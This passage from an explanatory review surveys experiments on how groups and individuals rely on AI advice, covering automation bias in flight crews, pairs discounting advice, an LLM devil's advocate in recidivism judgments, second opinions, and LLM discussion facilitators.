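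The p-values also look too small. The tests have 1,115 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of independent observations, but only 326 people took part. Participants gave roughly 1,117 answers about correct decisions, so the team seems to have treated each answer as independent, even though people answered several times and teammates rated the same decisions.

People who give themselves generous credit once will probably do so again, so repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from new people. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.5, correcting for it would raise the p-value for the difference in credit to the AI from 0.002 to about 0.05, before allowing for any similarity between teammates. With the same correction, the difference in the credit people gave themselves would still be significant.

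## Do other studies agree, and can groups be helped to use AI better?

Few experiments have compared groups and individuals given the same AI advice, and their results differ. Groups relied on the advice more than individuals did in the 2023 experiment, but in others they relied on it less or about equally. How the groups had to work probably explains part of the difference.

### A second person in the cockpit

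Aviation researchers studied the question in the 1990s, when flight crews already worked with automated warnings. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on the errors people make by trusting machines, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews in a flight simulation. The pilot kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever an event required a response. An automated aid announced the events and recommended responses.

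The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Missing an unannounced event counted as an omission error, and following a wrong instruction counted as a commission error, which is close to over-reliance in the 2023 experiment. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were, so they could have caught all the aid's errors by checking the gauges and map. In the two-person crews, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for other duties.

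On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six, and a second crew member had no significant effect on either. If two people each had a 54% chance of letting a wrong instruction through, checked independently, and could each stop it, only about 29% of wrong instructions would get past both. Judging roughly from the spread of the scores, the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to three-quarters of an error, but it would have detected a drop from 54% to 29%, which is about 1.5 errors out of six.

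Training reduced errors more than working with someone else did. Participants Skitka warned about both types of error made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after the standard training. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions helped much less, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect. None of these approaches reduced omission errors.

The crews did no better or worse than individuals, whereas the 2023 groups did worse. The crew members also didn't have to agree. The pilot could act alone, so the machine did not become a tiebreaker when they disagreed.

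### Pairs that discounted other people's advice

Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller studied advice from people and found nearly the opposite of the 2023 result. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), pairs gave outside opinions less weight than individuals did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, 252 people estimated nine quantities about US geography, demographics and commerce, either alone or in pairs after a discussion. They then saw estimates from other individuals and pairs and could revise their own.

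The weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice they receive. Someone who first guesses 100, sees an estimate of 200 and revises to 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. Individuals gave advice an average weight of 32.3%, and pairs gave it 19.5%. The pairs were more confident in their own estimates, and this confidence statistically accounted for the difference. It also hurt their accuracy. Pairs were marginally more accurate than individuals at first, but they lost that advantage once everyone had a chance to revise.

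Three psychologists objected in the same journal that pairs should discount advice more than individuals. They argued that a pair's estimate already combines two opinions, so an outsider's estimate is one opinion out of three and should get a third of the weight. A person working alone should give it half. By this standard, pairs who saw one person's estimate gave it 14 percentage points too little weight and individuals gave it 18 points too little, so the pairs were no worse at taking advice.

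Minson and Mueller answered that two people who talk before estimating don't supply two independent opinions. Their pairs' first estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the simple average of two people who had worked separately. To get the right answer, pairs would have needed to give a single person's estimate a weight of 52.9%, well above the 33.3% their critics proposed. This answer is convincing because it uses the pairs' actual accuracy, while the objection assumes that their opinions were still independent after discussion.

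The timing of the advice may explain why these pairs resisted it while the 2023 groups embraced it. Minson and Mueller's pairs had agreed on a number before they saw anyone else's, so they had a joint position to defend. The 2023 groups saw the AI's answer first and could build their discussion on it. These groups were also not reliably more confident than individuals overall, so they mostly lacked the overconfidence that made the pairs stubborn.

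This is only a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed in who gave the advice and what kind of answer people had to give. A direct test would be to show the same AI recommendation to some groups before they discuss a case and to others afterward.

### Conversation without consensus

Mohammed Alsobay, who had worked with Yin on the rooming experiment, studied how hearing from others affects people who still decide for themselves. In the MIT thesis *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, Alsobay (2024) had participants make predictions individually with an algorithm's help. Some could talk with other participants, and some saw a summary of their peers' decisions.

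Neither kind of contact changed people's trust in the algorithm on average, or how effectively they used its advice. But both changed how much trust responded to performance feedback and to explanations of the algorithm's output. Alsobay (2025) returned to the experiment in a doctoral dissertation, *Toward an Integrative Study of Human-AI Interaction*, and again reported no gain in accuracy.

If hearing from other people were enough to raise reliance, Alsobay would probably have found an increase. The lack of one is weak evidence that the need for agreement caused the extra reliance in the 2023 study.

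A 2026 experiment with logic puzzles found the reverse of the 2023 pattern. A simulated chatbot improved the performance of both individuals and groups, but error rates and participants' own reports suggested that groups relied on it less than individuals did. The type of task could explain the difference. Group members can often prove a puzzle's solution to one another, but not a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, so with puzzles they have a better way to settle an argument than deferring to the AI.

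Uncertainty affects pairs as well, though the evidence is easy to misread. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 128 pairs choose the best of ten travel routes, with advice from an AI that was right on two of three tasks. Pairs with exact information were right 91% of the time, compared with 51% for pairs with only ranges and probabilities. Pairs also agreed with the AI less often under uncertainty (43% compared with 65%).

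That result may not contradict the Purdue team's idea that unsure groups defer to the AI, even though it seems to. A pair that found every correct route unaided would have matched this AI two-thirds of the time, so the higher figure may reflect competence rather than deference. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's experiment had no participants who worked alone with the AI throughout, so it can't show whether pairs relied on the AI more than individuals would have.

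*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also lacks a solo comparison, but it suggests that teams don't always over-rely on AI. In a question-answering game, teams with two AI helpers missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. When they started with a correct answer, they switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. That rate rose above 10% when the two AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

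### A language model as devil's advocate

After the 2023 experiment, the Purdue team looked for a way to make groups question the AI. A devil's advocate is someone who argues against a position so that the group examines it. People in this role often argue without conviction and may worry about being accepted by the group. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model now several generations old.

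The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups, and each group judged eight defendants. This time the advice came from RiskComp, an algorithm the team deliberately trained on biased data. The team left Black defendants with fewer than ten adult prior crimes out of the training data so that RiskComp would do badly on them. In the pool of formal cases, RiskComp was right about 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 56.3%, almost the same as COMPAS's in the 2023 pool.

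The groups also worked differently than those in 2023. Members made their own predictions before they saw the algorithm's, and after the discussion, a majority of their final predictions decided the case instead of a unanimous agreement. Both changes might weaken the AI's influence, but the 2024 experiment couldn't test this because it had no condition in which people decided alone.

The team varied whom the devil's advocate opposed and whether it took part in the conversation. A control condition of 24 groups had no devil's advocate.

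| Devil's advocate argues against | Opening questions only | Live replies |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation | 28 groups | 28 groups |
| The majority's initial prediction | 23 groups | 17 groups |

The simpler version posted three short critiques at the start of each discussion. One group received the question, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The live version followed three steps each time a participant posted a message:

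1. It classified the message as an analysis of the case, a question to teammates or neither. It replied only to analyses.
2. It checked whether the analysis supported the position it had to oppose, which was either the AI's prediction or the majority's initial one.
3. If so, it wrote one or two sentences challenging the participant's reasoning, using the full chat log for that defendant as context.

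The model could not detect when RiskComp was wrong, so in the version aimed at the AI, it challenged people who agreed with RiskComp's advice whether or not the advice was correct.

### More accurate, but less satisfied

Groups judged different sets of defendants, some harder than others, so the team compared each group with all the groups that had judged the same case. If $x_{g,i}$ is 1 when group *g* is right about defendant *i* and 0 when it is wrong, the group's score on that case is

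$$z_{g,i}=\frac{x_{g,i}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation for that defendant across groups. A group's standardized accuracy is its average score over its eight cases.

Only the live version that argued against the AI raised standardized accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations compared with the control condition (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). Because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score is never above 0.5, the gain was at most about 7 percentage points, or about half a case out of eight, if the effect was similar across cases.

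The evidence for this gain is weak. The team compared four versions with the control, and a Bonferroni correction for those four tests would raise the p-value to about 0.19. If the gain is real, groups must have become better at telling when RiskComp was wrong. It was right slightly more than half the time, so they could not have become more accurate just by rejecting its advice more often.

No version reliably reduced over-reliance, the main problem the team had found in 2023. The live version improved accuracy mostly for the kinds of defendants in RiskComp's training data, and did not reliably improve it for the Black defendants whose risk RiskComp predicted least accurately. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the devil's advocate information about the algorithm's training data so it could help groups spot such cases.

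Opening questions aimed at the AI seemed to make groups accept more of its correct advice, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Perhaps groups trusted the advice more after considering objections and finding them weak. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect in either version. The team suspects that the model's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that challenging people's own opinions made them less willing to talk.

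The groups that faced live arguments against the AI were the most accurate and the least satisfied. Their members rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest of any condition, compared with 4.42 for those who saw only opening questions against the AI. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in the control condition. Their discussions were about 200 words longer than the control groups', and the researchers think the constant argument caused discomfort.

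Some of the irritation came from the model's limitations. It repeated itself, brought up facts that were not in the profile, and sometimes replied after the conversation had moved on. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A newer model might be less annoying, but a group could still dislike having its reasoning constantly challenged.

### Second opinions

A second opinion is a gentler way to introduce disagreement. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three preregistered experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people. Participants worked alone, judging whether movie reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI, and some also saw another person's judgment.

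When the second opinion always appeared, people followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The effects were stronger when the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often. They were similar when the researchers attributed the opinions to another AI, so people seem to have responded to the disagreement rather than to its source. The 2023 groups showed the opposite pattern, another hint that other people's views don't by themselves make people rely on the AI more.

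In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues let some participants request second opinions. The same trade-off appeared across everyone who had this option. Among those who used it at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. The researchers compared these people with similar participants who had no access to second opinions, but those who chose to ask may still have been more careful to begin with.

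### AI that manages the discussion

More recent experiments have used language models to help groups talk rather than to recommend decisions. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that groups with GPT-4o as a facilitator shared more information but made no better decisions. The best option was chosen by 23% of these groups and 31% of unaided groups, a difference that was not significant.

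Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), including Yin, had more success with GPT-5 in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. In their experiment, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, every member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. Each member's information favored a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

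Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored how useful it would likely be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It intervened only if the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100. It did not have the facts about the candidates, so it could not steer the group toward the right one. In some groups it wrote to everyone, while in others it messaged each member privately.

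All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) with a shared facilitator, the same number with private facilitators, and 15 of 46 (32.6%) without a facilitator. The difference between groups with and without facilitation was statistically significant (p = 0.009). Participants rated the shared facilitator more favorably than the private ones. The constant objections in the 2024 experiment lowered people's ratings of how well their group had worked, but facilitation did not.

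Part of the improvement may be more agreement rather than better judgment. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its members were unanimous, and facilitation made unanimity much more likely. In some groups, facilitation may have helped win over one holdout when the other two members already had the right answer. Counting majority decisions, as the Purdue team did in 2024, would help separate the two.

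The two facilitation trials also gave groups different problems. In the 2025 trial, every member started with information that favored the same wrong option, so groups had to overturn an apparent consensus. In the 2026 trial, members started out favoring different options, which gave them an immediate reason to compare what they knew. Neither facilitator recommended an answer, so it is unclear whether this kind of help would make groups more careful with an AI that does.
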